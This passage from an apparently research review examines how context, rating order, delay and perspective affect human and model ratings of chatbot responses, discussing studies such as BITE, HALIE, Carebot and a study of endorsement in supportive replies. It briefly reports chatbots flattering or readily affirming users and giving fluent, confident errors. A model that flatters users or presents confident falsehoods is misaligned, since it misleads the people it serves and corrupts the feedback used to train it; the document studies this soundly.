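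Malaviya and colleagues also measured agreement among raters, as the average share of judgements that matched the majority on each query. Giving context only to the raters raised human agreement from 71% to 75% for the first pair of models, from 66% to 71% for the second, and from 71% to 74% for the third, but none of these increases was statistically significant. Human agreement rose significantly only in the third condition, and only for Claude and Llama, where it reached 75%. Agreement among the language-model judges rose by 8 to 11 points in the clean test, and all three increases were significant.

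The human figures should be read with caution because this measure gives high values even by chance. If three people each tossed a coin to choose between two responses, they would be unanimous a quarter of the time and split two to one otherwise, for an average of 75%. If each also declared a tie one time in five, the average would be about 65%. People's overall preferences in this experiment were therefore only slightly more consistent than random choices, with or without the context.

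The raters' task changed along with their information. Before stating an overall preference, people in the context conditions checked each response against every follow-up answer. This made some explicit criteria hard to overlook and may have raised agreement by itself. It also makes the small effect of context on which model people preferred more surprising. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that the language-model judges reacted more strongly because they systematically check whether a response meets the stated constraints.

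Raters also gave reasons for their choices, which GPT-4o sorted into surface reasons, such as style, tone and length, and content reasons, such as correctness and relevance. When raters saw context, the share of surface reasons fell by 5 to 7 points. Malaviya and colleagues interpret this as less reliance on superficial criteria. But their content category includes whether the response fits the context, a reason raters could hardly give without seeing any. Some of the shift may come from this added reason rather than from raters caring less about style.

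### Invented context and real users

Malaviya and colleagues asked 251 people to review the invented context for 154 of the queries to check that it was sensible. By majority vote, the reviewers considered about 76% of the follow-up questions important and about 90% of the sets of possible answers realistic. This supports the individual questions and answers, but it does not establish that real users have nine such requirements at once or would care about each of them.

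Users may well care less than outside raters about whether a response meets every requirement they stated. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people preferred the answer that ignored their personal details about as often as the one that drew on them. A rater with a list of stated requirements cannot know which ones the user would happily give up, and a task that requires her to check them all encourages her to penalise a response for missing any.

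Invented context is also easier for a rater to use than a real transcript. She can see which facts matter from a list of questions and answers, whereas in a transcript she has to notice the remark about warfarin among other messages and understand what it implies. The experiment may therefore overstate how much ordinary transcript readers would use the same facts.

The invented exchanges contain no earlier attempts to answer the query, so the experiment tests only one way a history can change a rating, which is by revealing what the user needs. Invented context is a reasonable substitute for that purpose and lets a researcher change one fact at a time, but it cannot reproduce the experience of a long conversation.

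### Disagreement that remains with the full history

Even raters who have all read the same complete history disagree a good deal. To build the UPHELD dataset, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026, *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*) hired professional writers to script hundreds of conversations on everyday tasks such as choosing a car or fixing a printer. Language models wrote alternatives to the scripted continuation at each turn, and five people judged each alternative after reading everything that came before. Their average kappa was 0.33, and all five gave the same score in about a quarter of cases.

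This kappa is not directly comparable with the 0.70 for film recommendations. Two of the three UPHELD questions ask how similar a model's turn is to the scripted one, in content and in style. Only the third asks whether the model's turn is a reasonable way to continue the conversation. On that question, every model except a deliberately random one scored above 80%, and kappa is lower when most labels are the same. If raters call 85% of turns reasonable, two of them can agree 83% of the time and still have a kappa of only 0.33. Unanimity among five raters is also hard to reach. If five independent raters each give a turn its usual yes-or-no label 80% of the time, they will all agree in only a third of cases.

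Disagreement may persist because the instructions call for personal judgment. Subasic and colleagues told raters to imagine themselves as the user and ask whether they would be happy with the state of the conversation. Raters could give a low mark for too many words, an inappropriate tone or a failure to add anything helpful. The history shows what the user asked for, but not how many words are too many, so each rater has to apply her own limit. By contrast, a rater who can see a request for a comedy can make a more or less factual judgment about whether a film fits it. Since every UPHELD rater saw the full history, the dataset cannot show how much more they would have disagreed without it.

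### Changing the context instead of adding to it

The experiments so far compare ratings made with more information to ratings made with less. A few results bear more directly on whether observers judge the same response differently in different contexts.

Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, used short scenes in which one character asks another for an opinion on a performance, such as a poem or a presentation. Each scene specifies the second character's true opinion, from zero to three hearts, and whether the aim is to be informative, kind, or both. A fourth version states no aim. People and language models wrote replies, and 156 raters then chose between two replies to the same scene and true opinion, one written for the stated aim and one for a different aim.

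Raters chose the reply that matched the aim in about 66% of comparisons when people had written both replies, and in 75% when a language model had. If each pair appeared equally often under either aim, a rater who ignored the aim and always chose the nicer reply would have picked the matching one half the time. Under the same assumption, the 66% score means that the probability of choosing a given reply dropped by about 32 percentage points on average when the aim changed from the one it matched to the one the other reply matched. For replies written by a language model, the drop was 50 points.

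A reply that fell from 90% to 58% would still be the favourite, so such a drop is not necessarily a reversal. The result does show that a stated aim can affect choices between the same two texts. But the aim belonged to the speaker in a scene of a few sentences, and the raters had no conversation to read. Zhao and Hawkins also suspect that some raters gave too little attention to the stated aims and opinions and picked whatever sounded nicer. If so, the experiment understates the effect of the aim on attentive readers.

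Malaviya and colleagues varied the user instead. They had GPT-4o answer queries without any context and asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to rate how relevant each answer would be to different kinds of user. Gemini rated the same answers higher for users with a basic understanding of the topic than for experts, and higher for Western and high-income users than for others. People did the same task for a sample of 75 queries. Their ratings correlated with Gemini's at 0.65 for the user's age group, 0.53 for cultural background and only 0.28 for economic circumstances, so Gemini's ratings are an uncertain guide to people's. A rater who scores one answer for each kind of user in turn also knows what the researcher is varying, and may look for differences she would otherwise have overlooked.

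None of these experiments swaps one real conversation history for another while keeping the latest message and the response the same. Such an experiment is hard to set up. A response specific enough to be interesting often refers to something said earlier, so it seems out of place after a different history. If a response suits both histories, it may be so generic, like a reply to "Hello", that the history makes little difference.

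A researcher could reduce the problem by finding two real conversations that end in the same user message and getting a response to each. One group of raters would compare the two responses after reading the first conversation, and another group would compare them after reading the second, so each response would have the advantage of its own history in one comparison. If both groups prefer the same response, it is probably the better text. If each group prefers the response written for the conversation it read, the preference has reversed with the history.

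The number of raters needed depends on the size of the effect. The researcher would need about 75 choices after each history to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 0.82 to 0.62 in the probability of choosing a response, at the usual 5% significance level. About ten would be enough to detect a reversal as large as the beginner's in the earlier example, from 0.82 to 0.12.

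## How a rater's standard shifts during and after a conversation

Swapping one conversation history for another would show whether a rating changes, but not why. One possible reason is that earlier responses set the standard by which the rater judges the next one. That standard can shift during the conversation, and a user may judge the same response differently days later, after acting on it.

### Contrast, assimilation and anchoring

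*Contrast* makes a response look worse after a very good one and better after a poor one, just as lukewarm water feels cool to a hand that has been in hot water. *Assimilation* does the opposite. It moves the rating towards the quality of the earlier responses, so an adequate answer gets a higher rating after an excellent one. *Anchoring* pulls the rating towards a number the rater already has in mind, such as the last score she gave.

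A simple formula covers contrast and assimilation. Let v be the score a response would get by itself, v₋₁ the same for the previous response, and m the quality the rater is used to:

score = v + k(v₋₁ − m)

A negative k means contrast and a positive k means assimilation. Suppose v and m are both 60 and the previous response was worth 90. The rater then gives 54 if k is −0.2 and 66 if k is 0.2. Anchoring can also produce a 66, if she gave the previous response 90 and moves only 80% of the way from there to 60. A researcher could tell assimilation from anchoring by having half the raters score the previous response and the other half only read it, because only the first group has a score to anchor on.

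Psychologists have known about these effects for decades. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave people five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 for 8 × 7 × … × 1 but 512 for 1 × 2 × … × 8, though both equal 40,320. People apparently worked out the first few steps and adjusted too little from there. Contrast and assimilation can also occur in the same task. When people identify a series of tones by loudness, their answers tend to lean towards the previous tone and away from earlier ones. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) cites such research as a difficulty for scoring chatbots on an absolute scale, since the first model a person rates can influence the scores she gives to later ones.

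There is little direct evidence about conversations, and the closest evidence comes from web search. *Investigating Cognitive Effects in Session-level Search User Satisfaction* (2019) reports a laboratory study in which people needed several queries to finish a task. Their satisfaction with one query also depended on the other queries in the session. *Investigating Reference Dependence Effects on User Search Interaction and Satisfaction* found that satisfaction in 1,840 search sessions was related to gains and losses relative to a reference point. These correlations need careful interpretation because an easy topic or a skilled searcher produces good results throughout a session, so the ratings would resemble each other even if people judged every result independently.

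In *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020) tested anchoring by randomly assigning 77 crowdworkers to rate chatbot responses with or without a reference response on the screen. The reference had a score of 100, and workers could enter any number as a rating. The reference raised the average rating from 58.92 to 72.94 when workers judged readability and coherence on one screen, and from 61.25 to 69.02 when they judged them on separate screens.

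Workers' ratings rose towards 100, as anchoring predicts. They should have fallen if workers had mainly contrasted the chatbot's response with the better reference. But the scale had no limits, so workers who saw no reference had to invent their own unit, and some of the rise may have occurred only because the others knew what 100 stood for. Santhanam and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the number from that of the text. And the researchers supplied the anchor in this study, whereas PRISM's designers hid the slider's value because they worried that people would anchor on their own earlier scores.

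The reference also affected how much raters agreed. On the single screen, the intraclass correlation for readability rose from 0.74 to 0.92, where 1 means raters are perfectly consistent with each other. This doesn't necessarily mean they judged better, because sharing an anchor can itself increase agreement.

The language-model judges in *AMEL* showed assimilation, but there seems to be no comparable experiment with people rating responses in a conversation. If contrast lowers the ratings of all candidate responses equally, it is a level shift.

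### Ratings over a long role-play

A shifting standard might show up as a trend in ratings over a long conversation. Lu, Jeuring and Gatt (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues*, had 38 people work through a scripted negotiation about a software contract. At each of 23 turns, the other party had two possible responses, one from the script and one from a fine-tuned Llama 3 model. Participants first chose the response that fitted best. After the simulation, they saw the pairs again and scored both responses on six qualities, including overall quality from 1 to 5. Each person judged only 11 or 12 of the turns, to limit fatigue.

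Lu and colleagues report that the model's responses got worse over the conversation while the human-written ones improved. Their detailed statistics support the improvement better than the decline. Ratings of overall quality rose by 0.027 points per turn for human-written responses, and the model's trend was 0.029 points per turn lower. If the human-written responses are the baseline, as in the paper's follow-up analysis, the model's ratings fell by only 0.002 points per turn. The gap widened by about 0.6 points between the first turn and the last, almost entirely because ratings of the human-written responses rose.

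If raters had only become stricter or more lenient, both sets of ratings would have moved together, so the widening gap more likely comes from the responses, which differed from turn to turn. At turn 12, the script's negotiator offered a free consultant for two weeks, while the model's refused any discount, and only 5% of participants preferred the model's response. At turn 19, the model's negotiator was willing to limit the price increase to 15%, while the script's held out for 16%, and 68% preferred the model's response. The study therefore cannot show whether the same response would be rated differently early in a conversation than late in it.

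The script also put the model at a disadvantage because the user's lines were written to follow the human-written responses. After turn 12, for example, the user says, "I appreciate the suggestion", which makes sense after the offer of a consultant but not after a refusal. The model's prompt included the user's next line, and the model was supposed to lead up to it but often didn't.

Participants' choices showed no significant trend over the turns (p = 0.504), although with only 23 turns this is a weak test.

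### From single turns to a verdict on the conversation

When a user gives one rating to a whole conversation, she has to combine her impressions of its turns. She might average them, or go by the worst or the last one. With the invented scores below, a different conversation ranks first under each rule.

| Conversation | Scores of the four responses | Average | Worst | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
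| One serious failure | 90, 90, 20, 80 | 70 | 20 | 80 |
| Even quality | 65, 65, 65, 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| Steady improvement | 30, 50, 70, 90 | 60 | 30 | 90 |

Psychological research supports several rules. Smith and colleagues summarise research on the *primacy effect*, in which people give more weight to early information, and the *recency effect*, in which they give more weight to the latest information. The recency effect is stronger when people judge without delay.

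*Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (Chu, Ai and colleagues, 2022) tested how well turn ratings predict a user's overall rating of a conversation. Fifty-one users held 1,131 conversations with people playing a search assistant, asking their own questions. After each conversation, the user rated the turns in order and then the conversation as a whole. Chu and colleagues then tried to predict which of two conversations the same user had rated higher overall. Comparing the average turn ratings gave the right answer for 86.6% of pairs. Weighting turns by position raised this to 87.8%, and weights that favoured early turns worked best.

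The average turn rating therefore predicts the overall score nearly as well on its own as it does when early turns get extra weight. But users rated the whole conversation just after rating its individual turns, so they may have based the overall score on those ratings. People who give only an overall rating might combine their impressions differently.

Other studies suggest that the end is especially important. In the 2019 search experiment, satisfaction with the session correlated most with the last query. *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2022) found that a successful suggestion in the final turn mattered more than the turns before it. The study of 1,840 search sessions found effects of both the end and the peak. This resembles the *peak–end rule* from psychology, under which people remember an experience largely by its most intense moment and its last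 one.

These results conflict less than they seem to. The conversations Chu and colleagues collected averaged only about three assistant turns, and the first probably answered the user's original question. By contrast, a search or a request for a recommendation often succeeds or fails at the end. A turn can therefore affect the overall rating more because it matters more to the task, even if memory plays no role. To isolate the effect of memory, a researcher could have users ask several unrelated, equally important questions in random order. If the first or last answer still influenced the overall rating more, its position would be the reason.

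The worst-moment rule has had less direct testing. In *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, 96% of relevant turns belonged to satisfactory dialogues, compared with 43% of irrelevant turns. Dialogues with an irrelevant turn were often unsatisfactory, but many were still satisfactory overall. An irrelevant suggestion is a mild failure, though, and users may be less forgiving of an answer that loses their work or endangers their health.

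Raters can only penalise failures they notice. The woman who takes warfarin may rate a long, otherwise helpful conversation highly if she doesn't notice that one answer could hurt her. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) objects to conversation-level ratings partly because they can dilute the effect of the few turns that determine whether a user is satisfied.

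Rating each turn separately can miss problems that appear only over several turns. A rater who concentrates on the latest response may give a chatbot a good score each time it asks the same friendly question, even if it asks every few minutes. Smith and colleagues found that comparing whole conversations tended to work best when differences between models, such as average response length, emerged only after several turns.

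### Rating the same response days later

Even when users rate a response at the end of a conversation, they usually haven't acted on it yet. To collect later judgements, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built BITE, a browser extension that prompts users for a first rating after a chatbot conversation on one of nine topics, such as homework or travel. It prompts them again when they open an email, such as a booking confirmation, that is on the same topic and shares enough words with the conversation. Over two weeks, BITE recorded 182 conversations by eight people, who rated 71 of them twice, on average 44 hours apart. The table shows how the ratings changed on a scale from 1 to 5.

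| Quality | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell | Mean change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | above 0.1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | 0.045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | above 0.1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | 0.068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | 0.083 |

All five measures worsened on average, but only the fall in trust was statistically significant. Five independent tests at the 5% level have a 23% chance of producing at least one significant result when nothing has changed.

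Clarity ratings fell 29 times and never rose, but the change was not significant, probably because the test compared people instead of treating all 71 conversations as independent. The p-value of 0.068 is what the usual approximation for this test gives when four people's average ratings fall and nobody's rises. Comparing people is the right approach because one person who becomes stricter can lower many ratings, but it leaves a sample of eight. Even if seven of the eight had become less trusting, a simple test of direction would give p = 0.07. BITE shows that some people revise their ratings after a delay, but it cannot establish how often users in general do so or in which direction.

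Participants' reasons for changing their ratings are more informative. One lowered her rating after confidently telling colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learning from one of them that it had been repealed. Another read several papers after discussing a school project and raised his ratings of relevance and accuracy from "very" to "extremely". In interviews, participants also mentioned running code and trying out ideas. One cooked a recipe that had looked useful, but found parts of it confusing and needed help from YouTube. She had not rated that conversation in BITE, so her change of judgement is not among the recorded changes.

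Taking part in the study also changed one participant's standard. She said the repeated questions made her notice how readily the chatbot affirmed her, and she became more critical of supportive answers. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out hindsight bias, the tendency to think after the fact that one should have seen a problem coming. They also did not measure whether the advice had worked.

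BITE had no comparison group that rated again after the same delay without a related email. Raters normally change some of their answers even when nothing has happened, as the repeated choices in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* showed. Random inconsistency should raise ratings about as often as it lowers them, so it would not by itself explain a general fall in trust. A gradual tendency for raters to become more critical would explain it.

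### Separating new evidence from mood and order

When a user rates a piece of code, then runs it and sees it fail, she discovers a flaw that the response already had when she rated it. A bad mood or an excellent previous answer can also lower her rating, but only the failure is a reason to train the model against that response.

To measure the effect of order, a researcher could show people the same unrelated questions and answers in random order, so that each answer sometimes follows a good one and sometimes a poor one. Raters should also know that the answers come from different models, because otherwise a poor answer would give them a good reason to trust the next one less.

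Delayed ratings need a different experiment. Users could rate some code that works and some that fails, without running it, and rate it again two days later. The researcher would randomly choose half of the users to run the code before the second rating. Suppose ratings of the failing code drop by 1.5 points among users who ran it and by 0.3 among those who didn't. Then delay, mood and the experience of rating twice account for 0.3 points, and running the code accounts for the other 1.2. Ratings of the working code would help show whether users had become stricter, since running it should raise its ratings, whereas a stricter standard would lower ratings of both kinds of code.

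A user's outcome is less reliable evidence of a response's quality when it depends partly on luck. A user may lower her rating of a good restaurant recommendation because the food was badly cooked that night, or raise her rating of dangerous medical advice because she came to no harm. To judge such advice by its outcomes, researchers would need to compare the outcomes of many users who received it.

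## Ratings by the person in the conversation and by people reading it

Outcomes take time to collect, so most ratings are made before anyone knows how well the response worked. Studies that compare participants with observers often also vary something else, such as the question raters are asked or their training, so a disagreement between the two groups may have little to do with who took part in the conversation.

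Lee and colleagues drew three distinctions that help to sort these comparisons: output or process, participant or third party, and quality or preference. Together they give eight kinds of measurement, and standard evaluation used only one, a third party's judgement of the output's quality. Someone who says she enjoyed planning a trip with a chatbot doesn't contradict an observer who finds a mistake in the itinerary, because she is describing how much she liked the process and the observer is describing the quality of the output.

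### Five tasks with early models

Lee and colleagues based their evaluation framework, HALIE, on these distinctions. In 2022 they tested it on 1,015 interactions between people and four models: three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and AI21 Labs' Jurassic-1 Jumbo. People chatted about social situations, answered quiz questions, solved crosswords, edited summaries or wrote metaphors. The models are obsolete, but the tasks still show how participants and observers can judge the same interaction differently.

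In the summarisation task, 39 participants corrected model-written summaries in sessions of ten documents and then rated how helpful the model had been. Separately, 18 observers rated the uncorrected summaries of 100 documents.

| Model | Helpfulness, rated by participants (1–5) | Participants' edits per summary, in words | Summaries that observers found consistent with the document | Relevance, rated by observers (1–5) |
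|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextDavinci | 4.20 | 12.4 | 65% | 4.07 |
| Davinci | 3.80 | 14.2 | 57% | 3.70 |
| TextBabbage | 3.40 | 16.3 | 89% | 4.15 |
| Jumbo | 3.30 | 15.1 | 56% | 3.80 |

Participants found TextDavinci the most helpful, while observers found TextBabbage's summaries by far the most consistent. This is probably largely because TextBabbage tended to copy long passages from the document, and a copied passage rarely contradicts its source. Participants still had to change TextBabbage's summaries the most. The system gave the model each participant's earlier corrections as examples, and over a session participants had to correct TextDavinci less and TextBabbage more, a trend that no single summary shows.

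Participants and observers therefore judged different things. Observers might also have favoured TextDavinci if they had corrected ten summaries in a row. The metaphor task produced a similar split. Participants found TextDavinci the most helpful, while observers gave the highest marks to sentences written with Davinci, but none of those differences was statistically significant.

In the crossword task, 350 people each spent about half an hour on one of five puzzles and could consult a model. They rated TextDavinci the most helpful in every puzzle, at 3.14 out of 5 on average, while the other models averaged 2.27 or less. But its users got significantly more letters right in only one puzzle, and in another their solutions were significantly less accurate. Lee and colleagues suspect that participants mistook fluent, confident errors for help. For example, when someone asked which US vice president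 had resigned, TextDavinci answered "Richard Nixon", who resigned as president.

This is weaker evidence against participants' judgement than it looks. Each combination of model and puzzle had only about 17 people, too few to detect a moderate improvement. Across all five puzzles, TextDavinci's users got the most letters right (63%, against 47% to 56% for the others). In the quiz task, participants also rated TextDavinci the most helpful and answered most accurately with it. People seem able to recognise a clearly better model, even if they can't always tell whether it helped them with a particular puzzle. Lee and colleagues also compared the crossword ratings with the correct solutions rather than with observers' ratings, so we can't tell from this task whether an observer would have noticed the errors.

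The same person can also rate one model's replies higher in quality without preferring to talk to that model. In the social conversations, participants said that 94% of TextDavinci's replies made sense, compared with 89% of Davinci's, but they were equally willing to keep talking to either model. Davinci's replies were more often specific to what the participant had said (92% compared with 83%), and Lee and colleagues think this made up for their faults.

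### Both perspectives on the same conversations

In *Can Language Model Moderators Improve the Health of Online Discourse?*, Cho, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked both groups the same questions about the same conversations. They tested five chatbots meant to calm heated online discussions. Three were versions of GPT-4 with different instructions, and two used Cosmo-XL, a dialogue model trained to encourage considerate behaviour. Each conversation began with one of 20 real arguments from Reddit. A participant played the user who had written the controversial comment, and she and the bot each sent three messages.

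The participant then rated the moderator from 0 to 4 on whether it had made her more cooperative and more respectful, and on whether it had been specific and fair. Four other people later read each conversation and answered the same survey. They scored the GPT-4 bots significantly lower than the participants had on making the user cooperative and respectful, but about the same on being specific and fair. They scored the Cosmo-XL bots higher than the participants had, and the gaps between bots were smaller on every question.

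Observers can read the bot's messages, so they can judge reasonably well whether the messages were specific and fair. A change in the user's attitude is harder to see, because she may not write anything that reveals it. Cho and colleagues conclude that observers' ratings cannot accurately reflect how effective a moderator is.

That conclusion assumes the participants' answers are the accurate ones, which is doubtful here. The participants were playing characters, and those who liked their character more reported a larger change in attitude (correlation 0.37). They may also have overstated how much a polite moderator had improved them. Later comments in real discussions would be better evidence of a moderator's effect than either group's ratings.

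Perhaps the gaps between bots were smaller in the observers' ratings because observers who couldn't tell whether the user had softened chose something near the middle. Averaging over four observers doesn't explain the smaller gaps, since it makes each bot's score less noisy without bringing different bots' scores closer together. Suppose participants give one bot an average of 3 and another an average of 1. If observers can tell what happened in only half the conversations and otherwise answer 2, their averages will be 2.5 and 1.5. The order of the bots stays the same, but the gap is half as large, and a researcher would need four times as many equally noisy ratings to detect it.

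Language-model judges are also observers. When Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4 the survey, its answers correlated slightly better with the observers' answers than with the participants' on all four questions. GPT-4 also rated the Cosmo-XL bots too highly, and human observers had rated those bots higher than participants did.

### How reliably observers judge a user's experience

*Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely observers agree when they have to guess what a user felt. The study collected 1,053 sets of ratings, about five per dialogue, on 200 film-recommendation dialogues from ReDial, the collection that Siro and colleagues had also used. Observers were told to take the perspective of the person looking for a film, and they rated 18 qualities such as satisfaction, usefulness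 and rapport.

Müller and colleagues divided the variation in ratings into three parts: differences between dialogues (σ²_d), differences in how strict raters were in general (σ²_r), and everything else (σ²_e). The reliability of an average over *k* raters is then

reliability = σ²_d / (σ²_d + (σ²_r + σ²_e)/*k*)

The reliability coefficient equals 1 if ratings vary only because the dialogues differ, and 0 if the dialogues make no difference. For a single rater, it ranged from 0.12 for humanness (how human the recommender seemed) to 0.30 for accuracy and satisfaction. Averaging over about five raters raised these figures to 0.41 and 0.69. By the formula for averaged ratings, reaching 0.75, which Müller and colleagues take as the threshold for good reliability, would require about seven raters for satisfaction and 22 for humanness.

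Low reliability limits how closely observers' ratings can match the user's. If the observers' errors are random, the correlation between their rating and the user's cannot exceed the square root of their rating's reliability. One observer's rating of satisfaction could correlate with the user's at no more than 0.55, and the average of five observers' ratings at no more than 0.83. For humanness the limits are 0.35 and 0.64. The actual correlations may be much lower, since five observers can agree and all be wrong about the user. Müller and colleagues had no ratings from the people who had asked for the films, so they could not measure these correlations.

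The dialogues may account for some of the low figures. Even careful raters will have low reliability if the dialogues they rate hardly differ. In ReDial, people wrote both the recommender's and the user's messages, so the dialogues may have varied little in humanness.

Müller and colleagues also report that a simpler statistical model gave a reliability of zero for 17 of the 18 qualities. They attribute this to differences in how strict the raters were. But the formula above also includes strictness in its denominator and still gave 0.30 for satisfaction, so strictness can't explain the zeros. A problem in fitting the simpler model seems more likely.

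The observers' ratings of satisfaction, trust and intention to use the system rose and fell together, which Müller and colleagues interpret as a *halo effect*, where one overall impression influences every answer. Participants might show the same effect, and the ratings may also move together because a good dialogue is good in several ways. Either way, an observer's scores for trust and satisfaction contain less separate information than they appear to. Müller and colleagues recommend averaging several raters, asking fewer questions, and treating a language-model judge as another fallible rater.

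### A system that reviewers preferred and users did not

Reviewers and users rated Carebot differently. Carebot is a chatbot for people aged 18 to 25 who look after an ill relative, partner or friend. Garg, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Companions for Young Adult Caregivers*, built it by fine-tuning Gemma 3, an open model, on 9,500 synthetic conversations. Reviewers compared a sample of its replies with the original model's, without knowing which was which, and clearly preferred Carebot's, which they found warmer and less formulaic. A language-model judge was also given pairs of replies, each in both orders. It gave the same verdict both times for 46 pairs, and preferred Carebot in 39 of them (85%).

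Ninety young people then chatted about topics of their choice, half with each model. On average, they rated Carebot 7.38 out of 10 and the original model 7.44. In the Carebot group, 49% found the replies too practical and 22% found them too emotional. In the other group, 13% found the replies too practical and 47% found them too emotional, so neither model struck the balance that most users wanted.

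The judge that favoured Carebot, GLM 5.2, had written Carebot's training conversations, so it may have preferred its own style. A second judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, chose each model 14 times and was inconsistent on the other 26 pairs. The human reviewers had not written the training text, but they saw replies to isolated messages, while users judged whole conversations about their own lives.

In the user study, Garg and colleagues assigned the two models by time slot instead of at random, and about seven in ten users of the original model had caring duties, compared with about half of Carebot's users. They also didn't store the conversations, so no observer could rate what the users had seen. With 45 people in each group, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations, and could easily have missed a smaller one.

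The rating format also changed. Reviewers chose between two replies side by side, whereas each user scored a single model. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that people often contradict themselves between these formats. An 85% preference in pairs could therefore occur alongside almost equal average scores even if reviewers and users had the same perspective. The complaint about practical replies is more informative. No test before the user study covered the balance between advice and emotional support, and Garg and colleagues discovered the problem only when they asked users about it.

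### The argument for the participant

These results support a common argument for giving the participant's rating the most weight. She knows what she needs and has to live with the result, and an observer can't learn from the transcript what she needs or how the response turns out for her.

The person in a conversation knows better than any reader whether she wanted to feel heard, but she may not know whether a response gives her what she needs. A woman who takes warfarin, for example, may well approve of an answer that recommends ibuprofen, even though taking the two together raises her risk of bleeding. People often ask a chatbot a question because they don't know the answer, which makes it hard for them to check the response.

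*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) summarises research on this problem, including the finding that help from a language model makes people better at verifying claims, but worse when the model is convincingly wrong. In the paper's own study, 193 people rated model output on a scale from −1 to +1. Average scores were 0.34 for factual accuracy, 0.18 for how well they could verify the sources, and 0.09 for not being presented deceptively. Users can thus notice when they can't check a claim, even if they can't tell that it is false. Nobody checked whether the responses deserved these scores, and the researchers stress that their scale measures only how reliable the output seems.

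A participant's rating may also differ from what she says when asked to explain it. In *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), crowdworkers each chatted with one of six models for 10 to 15 minutes. A GPT-4o interviewer then asked about the experience and asked for a rating from 1 to 5. The average rating across 1,206 sessions was 4.58, about 90% of the way up the scale. Another language model scored users' general opinions in the interviews from 1 (bad) to 3 (good), and the average was 1.97, about halfway up the scale. The two measures were only weakly correlated.

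The two measures also ranked the models differently. Llama had the highest explicit rating (4.71) but the second-lowest score for general opinion (1.80). DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest explicit rating (4.38) but the second-highest score for general opinion (2.06). If users had added the same amount to every rating out of politeness, the order would not have changed, so a developer can't remove the difference by subtracting a point from each rating.

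Liu and colleagues consider the interviews better evidence of what users think. They may be right, but an interviewer who asks how a product could improve invites criticism, and a language model converted the answers into numbers. Its scores for general opinion correlated at 0.77 with scores the researchers assigned by hand. No observers rated the same chats, so the study doesn't show that participants are more lenient than observers. In Siro and colleagues' experiments, observers were also lenient when they couldn't see the history.

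The second premise, that the participant has to live with the result, is false in most experiments. Living with the result would give her a reason to judge carefully and a claim to decide what is good for her. But Cho and colleagues' participants played a role, and Liu and colleagues paid theirs to chat. Real users do live with the consequences, but usually after they have rated the response.

A response may also affect people other than the participant. A chatbot that agrees with a user that her husband is at fault may please her but harm him. A moderation bot is largely meant to help the other people in a discussion, so a user may resent it and rate it low because it moderated correctly. The case for relying on the participant's rating is strongest on matters that affect only her, such as how much detail she wants.

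Whether an observer can recover what a participant knows depends on the kind of knowledge. In Cho and colleagues' study, observers agreed with participants on whether the bot was specific and fair, but not on how much the user had changed. The user's needs fall between these, because she can write them down. If she wrote "I wanted sympathy, not advice," an observer could judge the response against her actual aim. She would find it harder to describe how the conversation had felt.

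### The argument for observers

People who favor ratings by observers can reply that an observer has no stake in the conversation and isn't the person the model is flattering. Several observers can rate the same response, and a developer can choose ones who know the subject.

Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) tested the first claim in *What Users Cannot See*. They had GPT-5.6 reply as a friend, as a therapist or with no assigned role to Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. They then looked for different kinds of support in the replies, such as soothing the user, offering another way to see the situation, or endorsing the user's view (for example, by agreeing that someone else had behaved badly).

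Two annotators with clinical training judged 60 of the replies, and 94 members of the public judged a larger set that included them. Of the 30 cases where both trained annotators marked an endorsement, a majority of the lay raters noticed it in 18 (60%, 95% interval 42% to 75%). The lay raters missed many endorsements even though they were reading replies to strangers and weren't being flattered themselves. This suggests that having no stake in the conversation isn't enough for a reader to detect this behaviour.

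It is also unclear whether the experts were right. Their agreement on endorsement was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.40 and a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.64. Chi and colleagues counted only the cases that both experts had marked, so they probably tested the public on the clearer ones. They also acknowledge that endorsement can be appropriate, for example when someone has treated the user unfairly. A person who fails to notice endorsement has therefore not necessarily misjudged how good the reply is.

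The lay raters gave the friend's replies 2.87 out of 4 for helpfulness and the therapist's 2.78, although the friend endorsed users' views more often and offered alternative views less often. Chi and colleagues think ratings based on preference miss this difference in behaviour. But the friend's replies agreed with the user's interpretation of events only 13 percentage points more often than the therapist's. Even if raters had noticed every case and taken off a whole point for it, the friend's average would have fallen by only 0.13 relative to the therapist's. Chi and colleagues had decided in advance to treat average ratings less than 0.5 apart as equivalent, so this test could not have detected such a penalty.

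The second advantage of observers is that a developer can average ratings from several of them, which reduces random error but not errors they share. If every observer wrongly takes a user's polite reply as a sign that the user has changed their mind, averaging a hundred ratings will make the result look more precise without correcting the mistake.

Subject knowledge is the strongest reason to use observers, but only when the observers have it. A crowdworker who reads the ibuprofen conversation is no more likely than the user to know that ibuprofen interacts with warfarin. A pharmacist would know this as either an observer or a user.

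### Separating perspective from expertise

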